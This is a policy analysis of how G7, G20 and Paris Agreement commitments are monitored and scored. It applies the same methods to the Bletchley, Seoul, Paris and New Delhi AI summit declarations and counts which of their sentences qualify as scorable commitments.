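An outsider would find it very hard to calculate that total, because the money passes through loans, guarantees, grants and development banks in many countries. Governments can also explain what their own figures include. The United Kingdom reported $21.3 billion since 2022, of which $8.8 billion came from the government and the rest from private investors. Canada reported more than $6.6 billion since 2021 and published its rule for which projects count. A project counts if it involves at least one item on a list that includes transport and energy, but also education facilities, health and agriculture.

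These details also cast doubt on the total. The EU's figure of more than $331 billion covers 2021 to 2024, so it starts before the leaders made the pledge. It also includes investment by EU member states, so adding separate figures for France, Germany and Italy would count some money twice. The EU, British and Canadian figures add up to about $359 billion. If all of that counts towards the $410 billion, only about $51 billion is left for the United States and Japan. Members evidently count in different ways, and the G7 would have needed to agree on one definition in 2022 to prevent this. The total also does not show how much of the investment would have happened without the pledge.

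Governments can also explain why they missed a target. The United Kingdom says it cut aid to about 0.5% of national income in 2021, below the long-standing goal of 0.7%, because of the pandemic's effect on public finances. It plans a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 and says it will return to 0.7% when its finances allow. An analyst can check this explanation against later budgets rather than accept it.

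The governments also report their own shortfalls. In the 2022 report, the G7 admitted that it had only partly carried out its environment and energy commitments. In 2015 it had promised to extend insurance against climate disasters to up to 400 million more people by 2020. The partnership responsible reported financial protection for only 150 million in 2021.

### How Toronto scored the same pledge

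The G7 Research Group has scored the infrastructure pledge more than once. Sharma and Moharir (2023), in *2022 G7 Elmau Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave every member +1 except Italy, which received 0. In their report on the 2024 Apulia summit, Rudolph and MacKellar gave every member +1 except the United States. Both averages are +0.88, or 94% by the group's usual conversion. (Sharma and Moharir's report prints the first as 88%, apparently by mistake.)

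The 94% score covers what members did between two summits, while the governments' 68% measures progress towards a five-year total. Under the scoring guidelines, members could also earn +1 without raising much money. In 2022–23, any public or private investment in infrastructure counted as strong action, as long as a member's investments covered at least four of five qualities, such as sustainability and climate resilience. The 2024–25 guideline took past progress into account but set no fixed amounts, and a member could get credit for announcing a funding package.

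Canada's entry for 2024–25 shows why spending data would help. The evidence includes a joint statement on undersea cables and an updated trade agreement with Ukraine, neither of which is an investment. It also includes 18.8 billion Canadian dollars for electricity in the Dominican Republic, where the analysts almost certainly meant 18.8 million. Comparing that figure with the US$6.6 billion Canada reported for the whole partnership since 2021 would have revealed the mistake.

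Unlike the governments' own reports, the Toronto compliance reports include a verdict on every member, even one that refuses to take part. They are better evidence of which government is falling behind, but the 2025 accountability report is better evidence of whether the money is arriving.

The contrast is similar for development as a whole. *G7 France* gives compliance scores of 100% for development commitments made in 2023 and 88% for those made in 2024, and attributes high scores on this subject to "low-cost actions directly within leaders' control". In 2025, total aid from donor countries fell by 23.1% after inflation, and American aid by nearly 57%, according to OECD figures in the Miami Herald. The scores may still be right, because most of the promises were not about total aid, but they don't measure whether the G7 was giving more.

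### What governments leave out

A government that writes its own report can choose which promise to measure itself against. In 2008 the G8 promised to reach at least 75% of people with neglected tropical diseases in the worst-affected countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. End the Neglect's *Lough Erne Accountability Report* (2013), a blog post from a campaign against these diseases, found that the G8 omitted this promise from its 2012 and 2013 reports. The 2013 report instead used an earlier promise from St Petersburg, which put more weight on research than on treatment. The campaign wanted more money for treatment, so it had an interest in which promise was used, but its point is strong because the omitted promise had a numerical target.

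The working group also stops tracking some commitments, a practice it calls "sunsetting". This is reasonable when governments have kept a commitment, its deadline has passed or a newer one has replaced it, but the governments themselves decide when one of these conditions applies. In 2022 the working group tracked commitments from the previous six years, plus older ones it still considered relevant. By 2025 the period was three years, and the number of tracked commitments had fallen from 50 to 43.

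The health chapters show how the list changes. The 2022 report had 12 health commitments, but the 2025 contents list has nine health topics. Two commitments on HIV have become one topic, and there is no longer a separate topic for delivering vaccine doses or for sending help quickly in an epidemic. A researcher tracking the vaccine and epidemic promises would have to start again from other sources.

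New wording can also make an old target easier to forget. At Évian in June 2026, G7 leaders highlighted their "willingness to provide support to the most vulnerable", according to IISD's *G7 recommits to development investment finance to drive shared prosperity* (2026). If the working group adopted that wording in place of the 0.7% goal, no future cut in aid could clearly break the commitment.

Even honest reports are out of date when they appear. The 2025 report's main table of aid totals ends in 2023, after four years of increases. The G7 notes that aid fell as a share of national income in 2024, but the much larger fall in 2025 came too late to include.

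### The G20, and checking by international organisations

The G20 has a similar process for development. Its Development Working Group, made up of officials from G20 members, publishes updates such as the *2024 G20 Rio Update* (2024). These updates track development commitments and match the G20's actions to the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals.

The G20 has also involved outside organizations in a review of its own work. G20 leaders agreed in Rio to assess the first full cycle of G20 presidencies since 2008. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) names the OECD, a South African research institute and the G20 Research Group as partners in preparing the assessment, although the presidency kept responsibility for the result.

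On trade, the G20 went further and had international organisations check its members' compliance. During the 2008 financial crisis, members promised not to introduce new barriers to trade and investment. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, they asked UNCTAD, the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO) to monitor their policies and report publicly. The reports began in 2009 and originally came out every six months.

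The latest edition, WTO, OECD and UNCTAD's *Reports on G20 Trade and Investment Measures* (2025), covers the year to mid-October 2025. The WTO sorts new policies on goods into those that make trade easier and "other" measures, which include restrictions. It found more "other" measures than in any period since monitoring began. Those affecting imports covered $2,589 billion of trade, or 14.4% of the G20's goods imports, more than four times as much as in the previous report. Together with older measures still in force, they covered 22.3%, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

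These figures reflect badly on a group that promised no new barriers, and those same governments commissioned them. However, the three organisations do not rule on whether anyone broke the promise, and they state that including a measure implies no judgement on whether it is protectionist. That restraint probably makes the reports easier for governments to accept, but someone else has to judge from the evidence whether they kept the promise.

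Trade also suits this method unusually well. A tariff has a rate, a starting date and a list of goods, and customs data show how much trade it affects. An organisation asked to monitor AI commitments would first need to decide what to count.

### What an AI version would ask for

None of the 50 commitments in the G7's 2022 report is about AI. The closest is one on digital technology in Africa. The 2025 report has no AI chapter, but its introduction to economic development lists AI among several new challenges, including climate change and authoritarianism. The trade reports check promises about trade and investment barriers, and the G20's development updates aren't about AI either.

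The G7 could include some AI commitments in its accountability reports without changing its rules, because the working group adds new development commitments from the leaders' statements every year. The Kananaskis commitment to work with developing countries on digital divides might qualify, but most of the G7's other AI commitments would not.

An AI version could ask each government to fill in the same form for each promise. For the Bletchley promise to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, the form might look like this:

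| Item | What the government would submit |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Its spending and staff for this research in October 2023 |
| Definition | Which projects it counts, and whether they include general AI research |
| Money | Amounts budgeted and amounts paid out each year, with private money shown separately |
| Other action | Agreements with foreign institutes and joint studies, with dates and documents |
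| Overlap | Any money or work it has also counted towards another promise |
| Delay | What it has not done, why, and when it now expects to do it |

The row for money matters because governments can budget money years before they pay it out. By April 2013, governments had committed all of the $22.2 billion they pledged under the G8's 2009 promise on food security, but had paid out only $16.4 billion, or 74%. A form that recorded only whether the money was "committed" would have shown complete success.

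The definition matters even more for AI than for infrastructure. If a ministry pays for a large computing centre that safety researchers use one day a week, it could report the whole cost, a fifth of it or nothing. Governments would need to agree on a single rule before any of them reported a figure.

A government that has done nothing should have to submit a form saying so. If a government submits no form, the compilers could use public sources and tell readers that the government did not take part, as the G7 did for the United States in 2025.

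## What does the climate stocktake measure that a scorecard does not?

The G7 Research Group and the governments that report on themselves check whether individual promises were kept. The parties to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, also check whether everything they have done and promised would together be enough to keep global warming within the treaty's limit. They do this every five years in a process called the global stocktake.

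The two approaches can produce very different results. Suppose three countries together emit 200 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and need to cut that by 43%, to 114 million tonnes, by 2030.

| Million tonnes a year | 2019 | Promised for 2030 | Actual in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Country B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Country C | 40 | 46 | 36 |
| Total | 200 | 196 | 196 |

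An analyst scoring each country would see that A broke its promise, but not that the promises were far too weak. If all three countries had kept their promises exactly, they would have earned full marks while emitting 82 million tonnes too much. Someone who read only the totals would see that excess, but not that A had done nothing, because C made up the difference.

### Why the stocktake names no countries

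The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 obliged industrialised countries to meet individual targets for cutting emissions. Many missed their targets and the United States never ratified the treaty, according to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change*. Under the Paris Agreement, each government instead writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and renews it every five years.

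Article 14 of the agreement requires the parties to assess their "collective progress" periodically in a "comprehensive and facilitative manner". The assessment covers emissions cuts, adaptation to a warmer climate, and the money and technology that richer countries provide to poorer ones. Governments should then take the results into account when they update their plans.

The parties agreed on the detailed rules for the stocktake in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. The rules, published in the *Report of the Conference of the Parties* of the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC), require the results to have "no individual Party focus" and not to prescribe policies. The information that goes into the stocktake must also describe the parties as a group.

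The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee that works separately from the stocktake. Its 12 members must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and cannot impose penalties.

### The first round, 2021 to 2023

The first stocktake began in late 2021 and had three phases. In the first, the secretariat collected information from governments, UN agencies, campaign groups and others. The main scientific source was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The rules also required the secretariat to write synthesis reports on emissions, adaptation, finance and the combined effect of the national plans.

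The second phase was a technical assessment. Harald Winkler of South Africa and Farhan Akhtar of the United States led three meetings between June 2022 and June 2023, where government delegates, scientists and outside groups discussed the evidence. The last meeting took 65 hours, according to the UNFCCC's *Summary report following the third meeting of the technical dialogue* (2023).

The UNFCCC's *Technical dialogue of the first global stocktake* (2023), Winkler and Akhtar's final report, distinguishes two kinds of shortfall. An emissions gap is the difference between what the national plans would achieve and what the temperature goal requires. Winkler and Akhtar put the 2030 gap at 20.3 to 23.9 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, measured against a path that would limit warming to 1.5°C. An implementation gap is the difference between what governments have promised and what their current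 policies would deliver.

The implementation gap measures compliance for the world as a whole. The G7's compliance scores have no equivalent of the emissions gap, because nobody has worked out how much the G7 would have to promise on AI, or on most other subjects, for the promises to be enough.

The third phase was political. UN Climate Change's *New synthesis report previews Parties' blueprint for decision on global stocktake* (2023) reports that by 2 October 2023, governments representing 180 parties had sent in their views on what the final decision should contain. Ministers and 29 heads of state and government then discussed the findings at three events during COP28, that year's UN climate conference in Dubai, according to the GST High-Level Committee's *First Global Stocktake High-level Committee*. Negotiators adopted the decision at the conference on 13 December.

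In that decision, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2024), the parties admitted that they were "not yet collectively on track". If every government fully carried out its plan, the world would warm by 2.1 to 2.8°C. Some projections from before the Paris Agreement had put warming at 4°C. The plans would cut emissions by 2% between 2019 and 2030, or by 5.3% if governments also carried out the promises that depended on outside support. To limit warming to 1.5°C, governments would need to cut emissions from 2019 levels by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035.

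The political phase also changed the message. Winkler and Akhtar had reported that reaching net zero required "phasing out all unabated fossil fuels", meaning those burned without capturing the emissions. The parties instead called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" and said that "transitional fuels", usually understood to mean natural gas, could play a role.

The climate stocktake comes closest to blaming anyone in a paragraph on the years before 2020. That paragraph notes that developed countries should have cut their emissions by 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020, and that this "was not achieved". Developed countries are a group of several dozen, and the paragraph names none of them.

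The decision would also be difficult to score country by country. It calls on the parties to contribute "in a nationally determined manner" to global efforts, including tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. If capacity only doubles, the world will have missed the target, but the text assigns no country a share of it, so an analyst could not tell from the text alone which government was responsible.

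### What the totals depend on

The parties can calculate these figures because they agreed on a numerical goal. They aim to keep warming "well below 2 °C" and to pursue a limit of 1.5 °C. Scientists can convert that limit into a quantity of emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from.

The national plans then show how much each government intends to emit. Many plans include conditions or cover only part of the economy, which is one reason the estimates are ranges. Still, every party had submitted a plan by the end of the first stocktake.

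Governments also report regularly on what they have done. Their first biennial transparency reports, which follow common guidelines and cover emissions, policies and support, were due by the end of 2024. The UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft decision dated 19 November, records 140 of these reports and 112 technical reviews by independent experts. The agreement has nearly 200 parties, so dozens of reports were still missing almost two years after the deadline.

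The reports and expert reviews cover individual countries, so outsiders can find much of the evidence about who is falling short there, even though the stocktake does not identify anyone. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, rates individual governments and estimates the global total.

The IPCC provides the scientific link between emissions and temperature, and its authors took part in the technical meetings. An account in Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters* describes them "pushing back on arguments" from countries and establishing that the national plans were far from meeting the 1.5°C goal. Without an authoritative source present, delegates could have spent much of the time disputing the size of the gap.

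### Did the first stocktake change anything?

The best test of the stocktake is the next set of national plans, which governments were supposed to base partly on it. Governments were slow to submit them, and the deadline of 10 February 2025 slipped in practice to September, according to C2ES (2025), a US climate think tank. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new plans.

The UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026) of 16 November, an earlier version of the COP31 draft, refers to a UN finding that the new plans show "positive uptake" of the stocktake's results. This is weak evidence that the stocktake influenced the plans, because the parties' rules require governments to explain how the stocktake informed their plans, and a government could do so in a paragraph without changing its target.

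The emissions figures are much less encouraging. A UN report of 27 October 2026 found that the latest plans would cut emissions by just 6% by 2035, when a cut of roughly 60% is needed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The estimate was significantly lower than the previous year's because the United States had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. So the total projected cut can shrink even if every remaining government keeps its plan unchanged.

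The UN Environment Programme's annual report found a smaller gap, with the plans delivering at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. The difference between a tenth and a third probably comes from which temperature limit is used and which promises are counted. Even with a common unit, analysts' choices greatly affect the answer.

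Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that the world would warm by 2.6°C if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same estimate as a year earlier. It concludes that the new plans did not meaningfully improve the outlook, and that global climate action has stalled for five years because good and bad decisions have cancelled each other out. The entire first stocktake took place during those five years.

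The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, prefers a comparison over a longer period. He argues that the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without UN-led cooperation, and that it is now heading for about 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges (Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*). The improvement is real, but the parties had already reported a range of 2.1–2.8°C in 2023, so most or all of it came before the first stocktake could have had an effect. Cheaper solar panels and wind turbines must also explain some of the improvement.

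Research on the first stocktake contains little about emissions. Better Climate Governance (2024) studied how the technical meetings worked by observing many hours of them and speaking to a dozen participants. Jeudy-Hugo and Charles (2026), in *Preparing the ground for the second global stocktake*, describe the outcome as a set of "signals" to guide national action and international cooperation. Such signals could affect emissions only through many separate national decisions, so their influence is very hard to isolate.

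Some evidence suggests that the 2023 decision changed what governments argue about. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, negotiators failed to adopt a general agreement called the Antalya pact. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the European Union insisted on repeating the 2023 language about transitioning away from fossil fuels. They blame the EU for the collapse in their article for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries also rejected the pact.

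Outside the negotiations, growing groups of countries were promoting "roadmaps" for moving away from fossil fuels. So the wording from the first stocktake gave some governments something to organise around, but three years later the parties could not agree to repeat it. They had also ended the annual dialogue on how the stocktake was influencing national plans. According to the Third World Network, they decided at the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, to end it in June 2026.

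### The second round and the fight over its timetable

Ministers launched the second stocktake in Antalya on 18 November 2026. Governments and others have until 28 February 2027 to send in information, and the technical assessment will begin in June 2027, according to the UNFCCC's *The second global stocktake*. The process should finish at COP33 in November 2028.

Governments already disagree about what the second Global Stocktake should emphasise. Developed countries want a faster move away from fossil fuels, while developing countries want more grants, technology and recognition that rich countries caused most of the problem (Roychowdhury (2026), in *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31*). India's environment minister called for a "360-degree view" that would cover achievements as well as gaps, with developed countries taking the lead (Gulati (2026), in *India calls for second Global Stocktake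 under Paris Climate Agreement*).

The most serious dispute is about when the IPCC should finish its three new reports, which cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change, and ways to reduce emissions. Many governments want all three in time for the stocktake, but India, Saudi Arabia and Russia have resisted a compressed schedule. India argues that scientists from developing countries need enough time to take part properly, and that the IPCC does not exist to serve one negotiation.

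In Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments narrowed the timetable for the IPCC's three reports to four options but could not choose between them. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the dates. All four options would deliver the first report in April or May 2028. The other two would follow between July and October 2028 under the two fastest options, but not until April and July 2029 under the slowest. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even the fastest option would deliver two of the three reports too late to inform it fully.

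The IPCC usually takes about seven years to complete a set of reports, but the stocktake happens every five years. Governments discussed the mismatch as early as 2017 without resolving it. On 4 December 2026 they agreed a budget that allows the scientists to keep working in 2027, but postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)).

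### Would a stocktake work for AI?

A stocktake needs more than a treaty or a series of summits, and the AI summits lack most of what the climate stocktake depends on. Some people want AI governance to copy the climate regime. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Palacio 2026), by the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio, argues for international verification and shared oversight.

AI summit commitments have no agreed quantity that governments can add up. Governments could total their spending on AI safety research or the number of models their institutes have tested, but they have never agreed how much would be enough. Computing power is easier to measure, but a government worried about dangerous models may want less of it, while one worried about unequal access may want more. Carnegie Endowment (2024), reporting on discussions about scientific agreement on AI risks, notes that AI's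 impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change.

The goals also change from summit to summit. The Bletchley signatories concentrated on the risks of the most capable models, while the New Delhi agenda focused much more on spreading the benefits of AI. A single total could not show progress on both, so governments would have to choose separate goals and measure each one, as the climate parties do for emissions, adaptation and finance.

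The summits have no system of national plans either. Many governments have published AI strategies, but each government wrote its strategy for its own purposes and on its own schedule. Adding these strategies together would be like adding climate plans together if one set a limit on emissions, another promised to train engineers and a third announced a research institute.

National plans might also be less informative about AI than about climate change. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models. Even if 90 governments carried out excellent plans, the risks from those models could still depend mainly on decisions in two countries. Plans from all 90 would be much more useful for a goal such as giving schools or hospitals access to AI.

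The AI summits have no common reporting format or expert review. A form like the one in the previous section could provide the format, but someone would also have to check the answers, and the summits have no permanent secretariat to arrange that.

Of the parts of a stocktake, only the scientific input already exists for AI. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. They assess what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well available safeguards work. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI for governments each year.

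Both could help a stocktake describe the current situation, but they can't set a limit for AI the way the IPCC converts a temperature goal into a limit on emissions, because governments have not set an equivalent goal for AI. The International AI Safety Report also doesn't assess whether governments have kept their summit promises.

The AI report does have an advantage over the IPCC in speed. Its authors decide its contents themselves and publish far more often. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line and have to agree the timetable, which makes the findings hard for them to disown but has also let them delay the work. Speed matters because the first climate stocktake took about two years, and a review of AI that took as long would mostly describe models that companies had already replaced.

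Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* proposes a Global AI Observatory that resembles the first part of a stocktake. The observatory would maintain four registries and publish an annual report on the state of AI. The report would cover the past year's main issues, standards and investments, the technologies likely to arrive in the next two or three years, and the choices facing governments. This would give everyone a common description of what was happening, but without an agreed goal, the observatory could not calculate the gap between what governments had promised and what they needed to do.

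Governments could start with a much narrower goal. Suppose the ten countries and the European Union that signed the Seoul Statement of Intent agreed to have their AI safety institutes test every new frontier model before its release. If companies released 20 such models in a year and the institutes tested 12, coverage would be 60%. With figures for several years, the signatories could tell whether they were on course to reach 100%.

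They still couldn't tell from the total who had fallen short. The British institute might have tested all 12 models and the Canadian one none, or the two might have shared the work equally. The missing eight might also have gone untested because companies refused to provide access. To find out, someone would have to compare each government's conduct with what it had promised.

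## How much of the AI summit declarations can be scored at all?

Scoring compliance starts with identifying the commitments in a text. Nobody seems to have published a sentence-by-sentence coding of the AI summit texts like the ones that exist for the G7. The illustrative coding below applies the Global Governance Program's five tests (discreteness, precision, binding language, future orientation and "we-ness") to five texts: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. A publishable study would need a second coder, who would probably get somewhat different numbers.

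A promise passes if it meets all five tests on a fairly strict reading. Many other sentences would fail on that reading but are marked as borderline because Toronto's coders have counted very similar ones before. The borderline sentences are of three main kinds.

Some sentences in the AI summit declarations have a binding verb but a very vague goal. The G20 Research Group counted a similar sentence as a commitment and scored it. That sentence, from the 2023 G20 summit, promised "further discussions on international governance for AI".

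Other sentences only recognise that something needs to be done. The manual normally excludes these, but Kirton counted "We recognize the need to respect intellectual property rights" from Kananaskis as a commitment. He also counted five commitments in a single sentence on quantum technologies that begins "We acknowledge".

Sentences that encourage others to act usually fail the we-ness test, yet Kirton counted one from the Apulia summit as a commitment, though it only encouraged "transparency and adherence to international workers' rights".

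Two smaller rules apply throughout. Only main clauses count, and a list joined by "and" makes several promises only if the actions clearly differ.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The signatories use "resolve to" four times in the official text, published by the UK government. The manual's lists do not include this verb, but they do include "are determined to", which means much the same.

| Wording | Result | Reason |
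|---|---|---|
| "Intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier AI risks | Passes | Names an action and a subject |
| "Broaden it with further countries" | Passes | A researcher can count the countries |
| "Support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | Passes | Support for specific work counts |
| "Sustain an inclusive global dialogue" | Passes | Promises to continue something count |
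| "Continue research on frontier AI safety" | Passes | As above |
| "Work together in an inclusive manner" to ensure safe AI | Borderline | Vague goal |
| An agenda that "will focus on" a shared understanding of risks, and on risk-based policies (two promises) | Borderline | Binding verb, but only an agenda |
| International collaboration "should endeavour to engage" a broad range of partners | Borderline | Vague, and only an endeavour |
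| Affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing" about a dozen issues | Borderline | Names subjects but no action |
| Recognise that countries "should consider the importance of" pro-innovation regulation | Borderline | A government could comply by thinking about it |
| "Encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent about dangerous capabilities | Borderline | Mainly asks companies to act |
| "Look forward to meeting again in 2024" | Fails | "Look forward to" does not count |

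Five promises pass, and the borderline cases would bring the total to 12.

The agenda is the most important borderline case because one of its two items is "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". Apart from research, nothing else in the Declaration comes as close to requiring domestic action. A coder could count this item because the signatories use "will", control their own policies and name a fairly clear subject. But the manual excludes statements that identify an agenda or priority, which it calls "direction setting, not decision making". Excluding the item seems better, since focusing on a subject does not oblige a government to adopt any policy.

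The sentence about meeting again contains the only future date in the Declaration, and the signatories clearly had the power to make the meeting happen. They did meet in 2024, but a coder following the verb list could not give them credit for it.

### The two Seoul texts

The leaders' Seoul Declaration, as reprinted by Australia's Department of Industry, contains five promises that qualify for scoring. The leaders continue to support the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and they support one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. They "strive to promote cooperation on safety research" through networks of these institutes. They "will actively include" a wide range of people in discussions of AI governance, and they aim to strengthen cooperation through the United Nations, the G7 and several other named bodies.

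Two more are borderline: an affirmation of the leaders' "common dedication" to cooperation, and a sentence about what governance frameworks "should" do. The leaders also "call for" more cooperation and "advocate for" risk-based frameworks, but the manual excludes both verbs. This count omits the Declaration's annex, the Statement of Intent, which would add about three promises, including the one to report progress.

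The ministers' statement is longer and has 11 promises that pass, more than any of the other texts. The verbs matter here:

| Verb | What the ministers promised |
|---|---|
| "Plan to" | Share best practices and datasets for testing AI; collaborate on safety testing guidelines; identify thresholds for severe risk |
| "Aim towards" | Make the work of different AI safety institutes compatible |
| "Resolve to" | Advance future reports on AI risk |
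| "Intend to" | Support the use of AI in industries such as manufacturing and finance |
| "Committed to" | Give small firms, universities and others access to AI resources; make more resources available to researchers; promote AI education; support advances in AI |
| "Seek to" | Involve developing countries in discussions of AI |

The ministers use "committed to" four times, about spreading and advancing AI but never about safety. Most of their safety promises are only plans and aims. The UK government's press release hid this difference by announcing that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". In the text itself, the ministers "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, with only "the ambition of" developing proposals.

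The safety promises pass only if "plan to" counts as a commitment. The phrase is missing from the manual's lists, and a coder who accepted only the listed verbs and close synonyms might reject all three promises that depend on it, leaving eight passes. However, Kirton counted several "plan to" sentences from the Kananaskis statement on AI. Counting them makes sense because a plan, unlike a hope or an observation, is a statement of what someone will do.

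The statement also has 19 borderline cases. Six have binding verbs but vague goals, such as a "shared intent to take meaningful steps" and a promise to promote "our shared vision". In four, the ministers encourage companies or other "relevant actors" to do something.

In the other nine, the ministers recognise or acknowledge a need or a role for governments. They "recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier AI, and their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. They also acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous systems. If the ministers had written "we will" in these three places, they would have promised to regulate frontier AI, promote outside testing of it and help stop it from acting against people's wishes.

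Kirton's treatment of "We recognize the need" at Kananaskis supports counting these borderline passages. But a government that recognised its role and then decided not to perform it could fairly object to a score of −1, because it had never promised anything. Counting every borderline case would raise the total from 11 to 30, so a researcher would have to decide whether to count them before comparing Seoul with other summits.

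### The Paris statement

Much of the Paris statement describes what the participants had already done. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they "have identified priorities and launched concrete actions" and "have discussed" AI and energy. Even if the actions were concrete, these sentences don't meet the requirement that a commitment be future-oriented.

Four promises pass, two in each of two sentences. In the first, participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both under the United Nations. In the second, near the end, they promise to "keep addressing" the risks AI poses to the integrity of information and to continue working on AI transparency.

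The promises about the UN are the easiest to check, because each should result in an institution, and a coder can see whether it exists. The scientific panel now exists, and Velasco and colleagues confirm that the UN has also established the dialogue. A very strict coder could still reject both promises because their subject is "participants", who include companies, researchers and civil society groups according to the opening paragraph. That would be too strict, since only governments can vote in the General Assembly.

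Including the borderline cases would add 11 to the count. Six come from a list of "main priorities", such as "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet". The manual excludes lists of priorities, although Kirton counted a similar item from the opening of the Apulia communiqué, "Deepening our cooperation to harness the benefits and manage the risks" of AI. In three more, the participants recognise or underline a need. One such need is for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. A promise to build the network would be easy to check, but no one made one. Another borderline case is a promise to "align" international efforts on AI governance.

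The last one concerns a new Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which "founding members have launched" and which "will sustain and support" various public projects. Toronto's rules allow a commitment to bind only some members, but the statement does not name the founders, so an analyst could not tell from the text whether a particular country, such as Latvia, had promised anything.

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a draft that was circulated among EU governments three days before the summit. In it, the participants write that they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international bodies. Neither version is a commitment, but an analyst could have checked the draft's claim by asking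 to see the mapping. The draft also has a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, which is missing from the Canadian copy. Anyone scoring the statement would have to find out whether that limit still applied before deciding how to treat military projects.

### The New Delhi Declaration

No sentence in the New Delhi Declaration, as published on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, clearly qualifies as a commitment that can be scored, and only two are borderline.

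The Declaration's only "we will" is in the preamble, where the endorsers write that "we will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. A lenient coder would count this as a commitment because of the verb, and because the G20 Research Group accepted a promise of further discussions. But discussions have dates and participant lists, whereas it is hard to see what would count as evidence of shared understanding. If an analyst accepted speeches about the benefits of AI as evidence, nearly all 92 endorsers would earn +1.

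The other case is in the conclusion, where the endorsers "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI". The word "committed" normally satisfies the test of binding language, but the manual excludes "general statements of aspiration", and the endorsers commit here only to advancing their aspirations.

Most of the Declaration is about nine initiatives and documents, among them a charter on access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers. The endorsers "take note" of seven of them and "recognize" the other two. A government can do either without any further involvement in the initiative. The endorsers mention "encouraging international collaboration" on skills once, but only in a subordinate clause before they take note of something else.

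Diplomats settled this wording before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the text dated 19 February. Governments therefore did not remove firm promises in New Delhi, but the draft is already marked "revised", so an earlier version may have had stronger wording.

Press reports mostly agree with the coding. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the text "did not include any concrete commitments". That is correct on the strict reading, and even the two borderline cases are hardly concrete. The Tribune's commentary *India's AI ambition faces structural limits* attributed the Declaration's lack of obligations to the same verbs, "takes note" and "recognises". Nolan was kinder, calling the week "big on investment, thinner on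 binding commitments".

Dawn's narrower claim, that New Delhi produced no concrete commitments "to regulate" AI, is also true, but none of the promises that pass in the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris texts is a promise to regulate either. The closest passages are the Bletchley agenda on risk-based policies and the Seoul ministers' recognition of their role, and both are borderline.

### How the texts changed

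| Text | Signatories | Passes | Passes and borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 30 | 5 | 12 |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 28 | 11 | 30 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 60 | 4 | 15 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 92 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 25 | 66 |

The order of the summits is more certain than the exact numbers. The two Seoul texts together have the most promises and New Delhi has the fewest, whichever column one uses. Bletchley and Paris are too close to rank, because Paris has one fewer pass than Bletchley but three more promises if borderline cases count.

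The subjects of the promises changed too. Twelve of the 25 promises that pass are about AI safety or frontier AI, and all twelve come from Bletchley and Seoul. Of the four from Paris, two are about UN bodies and the other two are about information integrity and transparency. An audit limited to promises that pass would therefore mostly cover what governments agreed in 2023 and 2024.

G7 leaders' texts contain many more commitments for their length. Kirton counted 47 in the 1,804-word Kananaskis statement on AI. The five AI summit texts together are well over twice as long but contain only 66, even if every borderline case counts. This lenient count is the fairer one to compare with Kirton's, because his coding is closer to the lenient reading than to the strict one.

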